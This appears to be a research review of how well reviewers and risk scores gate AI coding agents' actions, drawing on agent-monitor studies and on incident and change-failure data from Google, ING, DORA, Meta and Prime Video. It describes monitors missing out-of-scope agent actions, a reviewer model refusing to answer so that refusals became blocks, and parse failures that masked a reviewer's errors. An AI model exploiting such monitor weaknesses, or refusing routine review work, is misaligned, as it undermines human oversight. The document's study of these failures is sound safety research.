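In November 2026, Yang and colleagues used the same 128 requests to measure how much missing rules contribute to the misses. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba), each with its own reviewer. With the original requests, the reviewers missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (54%), 78 of 84 in Codex (93%) and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%). None of the three reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones.

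Yang and colleagues then replayed the recorded actions to the reviewers without running them, changing one condition at a time. Substituting a stronger model from the same company did not help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever the second stage called it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

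What did help was a sentence stating the scope. For a file-cleanup task, for example, the added sentence permitted deleting only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and to the login component. It gave conditions and did not list the permitted files. Both columns for each error below refer to the same recorded actions:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
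|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell. Moving a threshold would have lowered one and raised the other, so the reviewers had gained new information. The high original miss rates mostly measure how often the reviewers failed to guess an unstated rule, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that no reviewer had received. The low rates show how well a reviewer applies a complete and correct rule, because Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the same reference answers that define the labels. Real users may state only part of what they want, so error rates in practice may be higher.

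Miss rates can also be unstable. For Claude Code, the reviewer judged the same 24 actions under the original requests three times and missed 13, then 10, then 16, a range of 42% to 67%.

A stated rule helps little if the reviewer can't identify the target of an action. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the output of an earlier search shows who owns it. Yang and colleagues tested whether showing the reviewer earlier tool outputs reduces misses, using a common review procedure in ten model settings. With the original requests, the outputs did not reduce misses overall (the miss rate was 58% without the outputs and 62% with them). When the request stated the scope, the outputs reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2%.

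The statements changed the agents' behavior even more. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks in each product with the scope stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% in Claude Code and from 34% to 99% in Codex.

### The same operation under different permissions

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios, each with one operation and a written policy. Each scenario has four versions, which keep the operation the same, including the amount and the recipient, but change the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might be lawful while an employee's delegated authority is active but forbidden after a manager withdraws it. The operation is lawful in two versions and forbidden in the other two, so a reviewer that looks only at the operation gets half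 of them wrong.

Three people with experience in security independently labelled all 200 versions, and all three agreed on 186. Jing and colleagues then tested eight reviewer setups on 160 of the versions. Two of them, the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, matched the human labels on all 160. At the other extreme, Qwen3Guard, a model trained to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. Its built-in categories cover harmful subject matter, which a request for an unauthorized refund doesn't contain.

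The best setups in this test did far better than the coding reviewers did on Ji and colleagues' original requests, but the setups were given all the evidence that the labels depended on. The products and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, though the gap is consistent with what Yang and colleagues found when they supplied the missing rules.

Jing and colleagues also found that a reviewer can have a low miss rate because the software cannot read its answers. They asked the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B to write out the policy's requirements and its evidence before deciding. In one run, no forbidden operation went through, but 58 of the 80 blocks occurred because the software could not read the model's answer. The other 22 were denials by the model. The same fault stopped most lawful operations, so only 10 of 80 went through. When they forced the answers into a fixed format, the model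 still let no forbidden operation through in that setting, and 71 lawful ones succeeded.

A second reviewer does not necessarily help. On a separate set of 1,215 access requests, labeled by the software that enforces the access rules, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request. Requiring gpt-oss-safeguard to agree removed that error but also blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved.

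### How far people agree with each other

Jing and colleagues' experts could agree because they had a written policy to apply, but people agree much less on what an agent should do without one. *DelegationBench* (2026) had three people judge 156 scenarios, choosing among options that included acting at once, asking the user first and refusing. On the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all, each pair of people gave the same answer in 74% to 80% of scenarios. A scorer that exactly matched one person's answers would therefore disagree with another person's in 20% to 26% of scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.54 for this question and 0.44 for the full set of options.

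People agree more often when they rate safety or risk by a fixed scheme. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three annotators gave the same safety label to 70 of 84 agent actions, and two of the three agreed on the other 14. The benchmark excludes some ambiguous samples, including four that lacked a clear user request. Excluding them makes the labels more consistent but removes the kind of case that caused most of the problems in the coding tests.

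In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people rated the risk of executed tool calls from 0 to 3. Repeated ratings matched exactly in 91.5% of cases and were within one point in 91.7%, so ratings that differed nearly always did so by at least two points. In those cases, the two raters seem to have understood the action differently rather than disagreed slightly about its severity.

### Reading risk from inside the model

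A scorer can work from a language model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes its input, instead of from text. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property from these activations. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict the risk level of an agent's next tool call before the model wrote it. They first converted the activations into a larger set of features, most of them zero at any moment, which are easier for a person to inspect.

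For the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B, the probe assigned the correct level to 90.3% of 987 calls that it had not seen in training. The breakdown is less impressive:

| Labelled level | Calls | Probe: low | Probe: medium | Probe: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 876 | 818 | 40 | 18 |
| Medium | 42 | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| High | 69 | 17 | 3 | 49 |

The probe's 90.3% accuracy mostly reflects how common low-risk calls were. Because 876 of the calls were low-risk, a program that labeled every call "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time. The probe identified only 24 of the 42 medium-risk calls (57%), and only 24 of its 67 "medium" predictions were correct (36%). It identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, all of which the constant answer would have missed, but it rated 17 others as low.

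A probe on the raw activations was more accurate, at 94.0%, but it still identified only 30 of 51 medium-risk calls. On a different benchmark, agreement with the labels fell to 46.6% for the first probe and 52.2% for the raw-activation probe. In one stock-trading example, the first probe rated all five steps as high-risk, including one that only looked up account information.

The labels are cruder than any discussed so far. Tatsat and Shater used groups of keywords to sort the tools into three risk levels: 920 tools for searching and reading were low-risk, 27 for limited writing were medium, and 21 for logging in, sending messages or running commands were high. Sending any email therefore counts as high-risk, whatever it contains and whoever receives it. The probe's contribution was to predict what type of tool the agent was about to need, because once the agent has written the call, a lookup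 table of tool names would reproduce the label perfectly.

A reviewing model's activations may contain information that its answer leaves out. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) examined guard models, which classify an agent's behavior as safe or unsafe, and found that their activations separated safe from unsafe tool use more clearly than their outputs did. Showing that these activations predict damage would require labels that record whether damage occurred.

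### What the labels leave untested

Nearly all the labels in these tests record whether an action was authorized or how dangerous someone thought it was. For some actions, such a label is close to a label for harm. If an agent pays a refund after a manager has withdrawn authority for it, the payment is a loss mostly because it wasn't permitted. Jing and colleagues ran the operations their reviewers allowed and confirmed the effects, but this showed only that the refund or transfer took place. They still used the permission label to decide whether it counted as an error.

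For deletions, restarts and other maintenance, whether an action was authorized may not match whether it did harm. Yang and colleagues' out-of-scope actions include two attempts to restart services that did not exist and one dry run, which only displays what a command would do. Approving any of these counts as a miss, though none of them changed anything. Conversely, if a user clearly authorizes `make clean && make`, approving it counts as correct under an authorization label even if the command deletes the source code.

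In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners wanted to know whether an action was permitted, but also whether it matched their wishes, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. In a miss rate based on authorization, deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer database each count as one miss.

Codex's reviewer rates an action's authorization separately from its risk. In one of the replays with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. Its written reasons for 15 of the 16 approvals mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. Yang and colleagues count all 16 as misses, which is correct for measuring whether the reviewer enforced the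 user's limits, but some or all of the approvals may have been good predictions that the action would do little harm. Checking this would require data on the damage each action caused when it ran, and the replay did not run the actions.

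## Which changes to live systems cause incidents, and how that is known

Tests of agent scorers rarely record what an action did once it ran, but companies that run large online services have for years recorded what changes to their systems did. When a service fails, engineers look for the change that caused the failure, and their findings from thousands of failures show which kinds of change do damage. Many agent actions, such as deploying code or editing a configuration file, are the same sort of change.

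### Changes, incidents and postmortems

*Site reliability engineering* (SRE) is the work of keeping large computer systems running. The term originated at Google, which says these engineers apply computer science to systems, sometimes by building supporting parts such as backups. *Change management* is how an organization assesses, approves and records changes to its systems.

Atlassian's *What is incident investigation?*, a help page for the company's incident software, lists several kinds of change: new code, changes to infrastructure and configuration, manual change requests, and feature flags, which are switches that turn part of a program on or off.

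The Dutch bank ING, where more than 15,000 developers make thousands of changes a month, has a typical procedure for managing them. *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes* (Kapel, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) describes five stages: engineers register the change, assess its risk, get approval, carry it out in an agreed time window, and check whether it worked. They close the record as successful, successful with problems, failed or cancelled.

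An *incident* is an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality. ING grades incidents from priority 1 to priority 5 by impact and urgency. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) describes a priority 1 incident as having critical effects across the company or several parts of the business, and a priority 2 incident as having a medium impact on one part. Without grades, the number of incidents is a poor measure of harm. *How Incidental are the Incidents?*, which analyzed 18 online services at a multinational technology company, found that many recorded incidents didn't matter.

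After a serious incident, engineers often write a *postmortem*, a report on the impact, the causes and the repairs still to make. Google's template lists the root cause separately from the trigger, the event that set off the failure. O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem*, a made-up case from Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes a Shakespeare search service that goes down for 66 minutes and loses an estimated 1.21 billion queries. People were searching for a word from a newly discovered sonnet. The service's texts didn't contain the word, and each failed search leaked a little computing capacity. The leak was normally too small to notice, but under heavy load it brought the service down. The outage required both the surge of searches and a defect already in the software, so whether it counts as "caused by a change" depends on which of the two a researcher counts.

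### What Google's 70% figure counts

Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* puts roughly 70% of outages down to changes in a live system, and software engineers have quoted the figure ever since. The closest published basis is Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which covers thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017:

| Trigger | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| Release of a new version of a program (a "binary push") | 37% |
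| Release of new configuration settings | 31% |
| Shift in how users behave | 9% |
| Fault in a data-processing pipeline | 6% |
| Change made by an outside provider | 5% |
| Gradual loss of performance | 5% |
| Problems in managing capacity | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

The first two rows add up to 68%, close to the book's 70%, but the book's figure can't come from this exact table because the book came out before this period ended. Google presents these as its top eight triggers, yet they add up to 100%, so the percentages may leave out outages with rarer triggers. The table also groups outages by trigger, not root cause, so the fictional Shakespeare outage would probably fall under user behavior, even though the leak was a fault in the code.

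Configuration caused almost as many outages as code, which matters for agents because a configuration edit can be a single line that looks harmless. The table has no separate row for changes to data. *Change Management*, a reader's notes on the book, defines a push as any change to a service's running software or its configuration. An agent that deletes rows from a customer database changes neither, so Google's 68% figure provides little evidence about one of the actions that scorers most need to catch.

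Percentages are harder to get from other published work. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) analyzed thirty incidents, half from interviews with engineers and half from public reports. Such a sample can show how failures unfold, but not how common each cause is, because companies and engineers choose which failures to describe. *An Empirical Study on Change-induced Incidents at Ant Group*, an industry study presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023, covers a Chinese payments company. A collection of only change-induced incidents can help compare kinds of change, but it can't by itself show what share of all incidents changes cause.

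That share also depends on the unit. A company can count incidents, hours of customer impact, or minutes weighted by severity, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Change-triggered incident rate*. If changes cause seven outages of 10 minutes each, and other causes lead to three outages of two hours each, changes account for 70% of the outages but only 16% of the downtime.

Above all, the 70% is the share of outages that come from changes, not the share of changes that cause outages. If a company makes 100,000 changes in a year and has 100 outages, 70 of them each caused by a different change, then

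share of changes that cause an outage = (0.70 × 100) ÷ 100,000 = 0.07%

A scorer needs this second figure because it has to judge a change before anyone knows whether an outage will follow. Specialists sometimes confuse the two figures. Kapel and colleagues write in the introduction to their 2024 paper that the 70% is often called the change failure rate, which is a different measure.

### Change failure rate

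The *change failure rate* is the share of changes, or of releases to users, that cause a failure. The best-known surveys of it come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group at Google Cloud. Swarmia, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, quotes a version of the survey question. Respondents give the percentage of changes to their main application that degrade the service and then need remediation, such as a patch or a *rollback* (a return to the previous version).

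DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) defines the rate as the share of deployments that require immediate intervention. A release that slowly corrupts data for a month before anyone notices might count under the survey question but not under this definition, because it didn't need immediate intervention. DORA also reports a *rework rate*, the share of deployments that were unplanned and happened because of an incident.

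For its 2025 report, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals that June and July. It sorted them statistically into seven groups with similar answers on instability, speed, burnout and other matters. Three groups, which together made up 28% of respondents, had notable problems with stability. This shows that unstable releases are common, but the 28% isn't a failure rate.

DX's *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report*, a vendor publication, gives an industry benchmark of 4% and says that many organizations' rates now swing by 3 percentage points in either direction. Such a swing could take a team from 4% to 7% or 1%, so a single quarter's figure is a poor estimate of a team's usual rate.

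DORA's figures are self-reported, as RDEL's *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?* notes, and a respondent may never have counted the failures. Older results were also coarse. According to Apache DevLake, an open-source tool for measuring software delivery, DORA's 2021 benchmarks put "elite" teams at 0–15% and high, medium and low performers all at 16–30%.

Change failure rate has also fit poorly with DORA's other measures. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) reports that it did not correlate significantly with the other measures of performance in the first study, in 2014. In 2023 DORA redefined recovery time to cover only failures caused by a change, because the old question also included events such as a data center outage. In 2024 DORA added the rework rate to test whether change failure rate was a proxy for the amount of repair work a team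 had to do. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, likewise describes change failure rate as a persistent outlier before that revision.

The 2025 report also links AI adoption to more unstable releases. DORA describes this as an effect of AI, but the data come from a survey about how much people use AI and how well their releases go. The survey doesn't identify which releases contained AI-written code, or which of those failed.

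A company can calculate the rate from its own records instead. According to its *DORA* page, Apache DevLake divides the number of deployments with at least one linked incident by the total number of deployments, so two such deployments out of five give 40%. A deployment that caused an incident counts as a success if nobody entered the link, so missing links make the calculated rate too low.

### Tracing an incident to a change at ING

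ING is a good place to check how reliable those links are, because Kapel and colleagues had access to the bank's internal records and could ask its engineers about them. Engineers at ING enter a link by hand when they decide that a change caused an incident. The 2024 study counted about 1,000 changes linked to incidents out of 91,000 in the second half of 2022, or 1%. For the year from November 2022, Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues put the share at 2.4% of 175,000 changes.

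These rates are well below most of DORA's bands, but ING's figures cover every kind of IT change and count only priority 1 or 2 incidents, while DORA's count any degraded service that needs a fix.

Even within one half-year at one bank, the number of changes linked to incidents depends on how they are counted. When Kapel and colleagues searched two fields of the incident records, "caused by change" and "solution", for the numbers of changes, they found about 4,000 changes instead of 1,000. About 700 of those were fixes for the incident rather than causes of it. An automated search can easily confuse the two, because incidents lead to a lot of further work on the same systems. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) examined 1,302 tasks and 2,203 code reviews from such follow-up work in the Wikimedia project alone.

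When nobody has recorded which change caused an incident, timing is the obvious clue. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) instructs an automated investigator to give top priority to changes made within minutes before an alert. Kapel and colleagues tested the use of timing on 153 pairs of an incident and the change known to have caused it. In every pair, the incident came within an hour of the change. Yet the change closest in time to the incident was the cause in only 9.8% of cases, and the cause was among the five closest changes in 35.3%.

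The likely reason is that ING made about 500 changes a day in that period, so an incident often followed several recent changes. In an earlier study at IBM, which Kapel and colleagues were replicating, the change closest in time to the incident had caused it in 30% of cases. Adding clues such as the responsible team and the words shared by the incident and change records raised the figure to 58% at IBM, but only to 22.2% at ING.

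Kapel and colleagues also tried to recover missing links between changes and incidents by matching those on the same application whose descriptions shared unusual words. This method suggested 13,000 new links. In one department of about 150 engineers, staff who knew the systems reviewed 37 of the suggestions and considered 9 likely to be real. Most of the false links joined unrelated parts of the same application.

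Nine out of 37 is 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 40%. If that share held across the bank, the record would be missing thousands of links, but one department is weak evidence for that. The nine were routine events that followed a change to network routing or a disaster recovery exercise, in which the bank simulates a major failure. Another such exercise explains why the ratio of incident-causing changes to other changes rose to 13% on one day in November 2022, compared with about 1% overall. So the record contains some "incidents" that did little or no unwanted damage.

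A more elaborate method combined the shared words with the other clues. On old records with known links, about 52% of the links it identified matched ones engineers had entered. When engineers judged 12 of its new suggestions, they confirmed none. Twelve is a small sample, but the drop suggests that testing a tracing method only on links people have already found can overstate its accuracy, because those links may be easier to find.

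The more elaborate method does at least treat a missing link as missing information, not as proof that a change was harmless. For a change with features *x*, it uses the relation

P(caused an incident | *x*) = P(has a recorded link | *x*) ÷ P(has a recorded link | caused an incident)

If 1% of changes of some type have a recorded link to an incident, and engineers record half of all true links, the real rate of changes causing incidents is 1% ÷ 0.5 = 2%. This correction works only if engineers are equally likely to record a link for every change that causes an incident. That is doubtful at ING, because an obvious failure minutes after a release is much easier to trace than a subtle one.

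Releasing changes in stages gives better evidence of what caused an incident than timing or wording does. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends applying a change to a small fraction of traffic at a time, mainly to limit the damage. This also creates a comparison group. If errors rise only on the servers that have the change, the change is much more likely to be the cause than if it had merely come before the errors.

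### Delayed effects and near misses

Some changes cause damage long after they are made. *Incidents*, a practitioner's review of outages, describes two network switches that were supposed to have matching configurations so that either could take over from the other. One drifted from its intended configuration, and nothing happened for months. Then the other switch failed, the first could not take over, and the network went down. An investigator who listed only recent changes would have missed the cause. *Incidents* also warns that engineers don't always know why a system failed.

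Kapel and colleagues selected harmless changes for comparison partly by requiring that no incident had followed within 14 days. The IBM study had used 30 days. Any such limit ignores damage that appears later, and the right limit varies between companies. At IBM, 11% of incidents in a sample of 100 came on the same day as the change that caused them, compared with all 153 at ING. This gap may partly reflect how fast each company works and partly which links between changes and incidents its engineers spotted.

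The count also omits near misses and lower-priority incidents. ING's two studies include only incidents of priority 1 and 2, so a change counts as harmless if it caused a priority 3 incident or if an engineer reversed it just before it would have taken down a payment system. The closing code "successful with problems" might identify some of these changes, if engineers use it.

Incident records also sometimes lack a link to the change that caused the incident, because the people who keep them put off recording it until service is restored and then never do it. Kapel, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Incident Management*, interviewed 15 experts at ING and found that one of the main difficulties was balancing quick resolution of an incident against following procedures. They recommend blameless postmortems, which look for causes without accusing anyone, so that engineers have less reason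 to keep quiet about a mistake.

### Does approval prevent incidents?

Many organizations require someone outside the team to approve a change, and some send important changes to a committee called a *change advisory board*. At ING, at least two independent reviewers must approve any change to a live system, and the product owner must accept its risk. These approvals resemble the gate on an agent's actions, so evidence on whether they work would be useful.

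ING cancels changes that aren't approved, so its records contain no outcomes for them to compare with those of approved changes. The records do show that some approved changes still cause serious incidents, and that the rule-based risk score available to the approvers was little better than chance.

Brush (2020), in *Move Fast to Unbreak Things*, argues that when engineers slow down after an outage, further failures become more likely. One plausible reason is that delayed changes pile up and go out together, and a large release is harder to test and its failures are harder to trace.

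DORA's survey fits this argument but doesn't establish it. In 2025, 40% of respondents were in the two groups that best combined speed and stability, and DORA concludes that the supposed trade-off between these qualities is a myth. But a team with a simple, well-tested system can release both quickly and safely, and a team with a fragile system won't make it safe by releasing at the same pace. Another 17% of respondents were in a group with stable systems and inefficient procedures, and the survey can't show whether those procedures helped keep the systems stable or just wasted time. To measure the effect of approval, a company could randomly assign comparable low-risk changes to full approval or a quick check by a colleague, then compare the failures.

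Instead of inspecting every release, Google sets an *error budget*, the amount of unreliability that a service is allowed over some period. *Tenets of SRE*, an O'Reilly extract from Google's book, says that the aim is to use this budget to release features as fast as possible, not to have zero outages. A team's failure rate therefore partly reflects how much risk it has chosen to take.

### What a record of agent actions would need

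A company could start from the incident records it already has. *FIXME* (2021), a paper on reliability in cloud systems, lists the usual contents: a description, the severity, the affected components, when the outage began and ended, how engineers resolved it, and the identifier of the change that caused it. To test a risk score, the record would also have to cover the actions that caused no incident, and include:

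- the exact tool call, the session it belonged to and the user's request;
- the score, the version of the scorer and the gate's decision, all saved before the action ran;
- the state of the affected files, data or services before and after;
- any damage found during a fixed follow-up period, measured in units such as hours of lost work or downtime;
- whether the people affected wanted the result;
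- reversals and near misses, even if no user noticed;
- for each link between an action and an incident, who or what made it, how confident they were, and whether the action was a cause or a repair.

The session matters because an agent may split one change into many actions, so an incident rate for changes can't simply serve as the base rate for actions. For example, if each change takes 50 tool calls, 1% of changes cause an incident, and a single call does the damage in each of those, then only 0.02% of calls are harmful.

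Someone would also have to inspect a random sample of the actions with no reported damage. Otherwise, harmful actions that were never linked to the damage they caused would count as safe, as unlinked changes do in the change records. When harm is rare, the sample has to be large. If inspectors examine *n* actions and find no damage, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. Finding no damage in 1,000 actions would leave open a rate of up to 0.3%, and ruling out a rate above 0.02% would take about 15,000 inspections that found no damage.

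## How well models predict which code changes will cause incidents

A company that records which changes caused incidents can train a model on those records to score new changes before release. Software researchers call this *just-in-time defect prediction*, because the prediction comes when a developer submits the change. Unlike most tests of agent scorers, studies of this method compare scores based on information available beforehand with records of whether harm followed.

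### Features and labels

In 2013, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, tested the idea on more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. Their model used 14 features of each change, in five groups:

- **Diffusion:** how many subsystems, directories and files the change touches, and how evenly it is spread among the files.
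- **Size:** how many lines it adds and deletes, and how long the files already were.
- **Purpose:** whether it repairs a defect, since repairs often introduce new defects.
- **History:** how many developers have worked on the files before, and how recently.
- **Experience:** how much the developer has already contributed to the project.

Most of these are simple counts. The measure of spread is *entropy*. If a change touches *n* files and *p*ₖ is the share of its modified lines that fall in file *k*, then

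spread = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ log₂ *p*ₙ) ÷ log₂ *n*

A change that modifies 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files has a spread of 1.46 ÷ 1.58 = 0.92, where 1 is the maximum. If nearly all the lines were in one file, the spread would be close to 0.

The model classified 68% of changes correctly and caught 64% of those that introduced a defect. Developers who used its scores to decide what to review first could find 35% of the changes that introduced defects by reading 20% of the modified code. However, Kamei and colleagues gave every defect the same weight, so these figures don't measure how well the model finds the changes that do serious damage.

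The labels in this field are often doubtful too. Usually nobody has recorded which change introduced a defect, so researchers infer it with a method called SZZ. They find the change that fixed the defect, identify the lines it altered, and attribute the defect to whichever earlier change last touched those lines. This can pick the wrong change if the fix also tidied up nearby code, and it misses defects that nobody has fixed. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2022) consider inaccurate labels a severe threat to the validity of defect prediction research.

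Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has better labels, which let it train a model to predict harm to users and not just mistakes in code. Its engineers review every severe incident and record the trigger, which is often a code change, according to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024). Severe incidents include the failure of a product's core function with no workaround, and serious problems with privacy, security or billing.

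### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta's *Diff Risk Score* estimates how likely a code change (a "diff") is to cause a severe incident. Meta developed the score to loosen its *code freezes*, periods such as Black Friday when teams stop releasing changes. With the score, Meta can hold back only the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of changes, depending on how much is at stake.

The version in use when Abreu and colleagues wrote was a *logistic regression*, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability *p*:

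log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each *x* is a feature, and the model learns the weights *b* from past changes. Meta's engineers chose about a dozen features from nearly 100 candidates. These include the number of files, the code's complexity, the author's record of earlier changes, whether the files belong to a critical service, and whether an earlier change to the same file or folder caused a severe incident. The model doesn't read the code itself, so it may flag a change that only adds comments because an earlier change to that file caused a severe incident.

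Abreu and colleagues compared this model with iDiffLlama-13B, a language model that Meta had trained further on its own code and past changes. Its input is the title of the change, the author's test plan and the altered lines. The researchers fine-tuned it on past changes labeled 1 if they had caused a severe incident and 0 otherwise. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "1". They chose not to prompt a model for a number, because the scores might not be comparable from one change to the next.

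They trained the models on changes from January 2022 to early May 2023 and tested them on changes from July to early October 2023. Splitting by date is realistic because a model in use can learn only from the past. They resampled the training data to have five harmless changes for every harmful one, so the raw scores would be much too high as probabilities without a correction. They did not resample the test data, which had 181,052 changes and 305 severe incidents, a base rate of 0.17%.

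| Share of changes flagged | Changes flagged | Incidents caught, logistic regression | Incidents caught, fine-tuned model | Precision, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 9,053 | 57 (18.7%) | 80 (26.2%) | 0.9% |
| Riskiest 10% | 18,105 | 85 (27.9%) | 129 (42.3%) | 0.7% |
| Riskiest 50% | 90,526 | 258 (84.6%) | 270 (88.5%) | 0.3% |

The percentages of incidents caught are from the paper. The counts and precision follow from them, if each incident corresponds to one change.

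The fine-tuned model ranks changes by risk much better than chance. When it flags the riskiest 5% of changes, it catches 80 of the 305 severe incidents in the test, while flagging 5% at random would catch about 15. But 8,973 of the 9,053 flagged changes caused no severe incident, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct. At this threshold, the miss rate is 74% and the false-block rate is 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the share of incidents caught is about 22% to 31%.

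The lower-scoring half of the changes still accounts for about 35 incidents, or 1 in every 2,600 changes. A low-scoring change is therefore much less likely to cause an incident, but it can still cause one.

Abreu and colleagues don't report an AUROC, but joining the points for the three thresholds with straight lines gives rough estimates of 0.76 for the fine-tuned model and 0.70 for the logistic regression.

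Training the language model itself on incidents made a large difference. With the model left unchanged, a small classifier trained on its internal representation of each change caught 12.1% of incidents at the 5% threshold, fewer than the logistic regression. A larger language model, with 34 billion parameters but no earlier training on code changes, caught 23.6% after fine-tuning, slightly fewer than the smaller one. Reading the code helps, but a model apparently also has to learn which kinds of change have caused incidents at the company.

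The model also predicted incidents in another part of Meta. Abreu and colleagues tested it on a second organization, whose changes affected a separate part of the code and caused 160 severe incidents. Flagging the riskiest 5% of changes caught 35 of these incidents (21.9%), compared with 19 for that organization's existing logistic regression. Flagging the riskiest 50% caught 88.8%. Both organizations use the same development tools and incident review process, so this is weaker evidence that the model would work at another company.

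A feature that predicts incidents doesn't necessarily cause them. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related model in which changes had higher risk if they had more reviewers or touched code that automated tests covered more thoroughly. Experienced engineers probably recognize dangerous changes and check them more carefully, but some still fail. Removing reviewers would lower a change's score but make the change more dangerous, so even an accurate score can be a bad guide to making changes safer. Meta therefore picks features that don't encourage developers to take such steps.

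### What happened when Meta relaxed its freezes

Before it had a model, Meta asked experts to list the risky parts of the code. Mockus and colleagues checked these lists against past incidents and found that they would have flagged 27.3% of changes and caught 38.5% of severe incidents, modestly better than the 27.3% expected by chance. A model that scored files caught 56.0% when it flagged the same share of changes, and one that scored whole changes caught 60.8%.

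Meta first relied on the file model for a major event in July 2023, during three days of record traffic. The model flagged 26% of changes, and developers released about a third of those anyway after giving an approved reason. Mockus and colleagues report no severe incidents during those three days.

Meta used the model that scores whole changes during the winter holidays of 2023, and it flagged 16% of changes. Developers released 42% more changes than during the previous winter's freeze, and severe incidents fell by 52%. Severe incidents per released change therefore fell by about two-thirds (0.48 ÷ 1.42 = 0.34). Mockus and colleagues credit the model, but there was no comparison group, so better testing, better monitoring or chance could explain part of the drop.

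Meta gave another example in August 2025. It said that during a 2024 partner event, developers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, "with minimal production impact", but it didn't say how many incidents occurred. The changes would have caused about four severe incidents if they were as safe as the safer half of the 2023 test set, or about 17 at the overall base rate. Either number might count as minimal for a company of Meta's size.

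Meta now also uses the Diff Risk Score to decide which changes can go live without human review, including changes written by AI agents. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. An agent's change normally has to score among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if it comes from a *runbook* (a fixed set of instructions for one type of task) with a good record. A language model then reads the change and must find only safe kinds of edit, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. The paper reports that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them into the main code.

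Changes that RADAR reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. This shows that the system as a whole picks out very safe changes, but not that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR accepts mainly simple work, such as removing unused code, while people get the hard cases. In the 2023 test, the riskier half of changes caused nearly eight times as many severe incidents as the safer half, so one would expect a large difference even if the automated reviewer added nothing.

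Adams and colleagues also conclude that moving a threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% did not make releases less safe. But they report incident and reversal rates only for all the reviewed changes together, not separately for before and after the move, so readers could not detect a rise in the incident rate from extremely low to very low. They acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, that engineers fix some failures without declaring an incident, and that it can be hard to tell which of several recent changes caused an incident.

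### Prime Video's much higher accuracy

Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, freezes code releases during live events such as football matches. Kurup, Suh and colleagues trained a model to find the risky changes so that the rest could go ahead (*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, 2026). It uses 28 features of the code and the change, such as how deeply the code nests conditions, how many lines the change adds and how many style rules the code breaks. They left out the programmer's record and the history of the files to protect privacy and to make the model work for new projects.

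The abstract reports a recall of 0.83, which is a miss rate of 17%, and an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Both figures are averages over two datasets, one from Prime Video and one from open-source Apache projects. On Prime Video's data alone, the best model had a recall of 78.8% and a precision of 92.6%. Meta's precision was 0.9%, but its test set had a much smaller share of risky changes. At Prime Video, 149 of the 2,980 changes (5%) were risky, about 30 times Meta's share.

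If the Prime Video model kept the same error rates on Meta's changes, its precision would fall from 93% to about 29%, because a much smaller share of Meta's changes are risky. The Prime Video results imply that the model caught about 117 of the 149 risky changes and wrongly flagged about 9 of the 2,831 others, a false-block rate of 0.33%. Among 100,000 changes with Meta's base rate, about 168 would be risky. The model would catch 133 of them and wrongly flag about 330 others.

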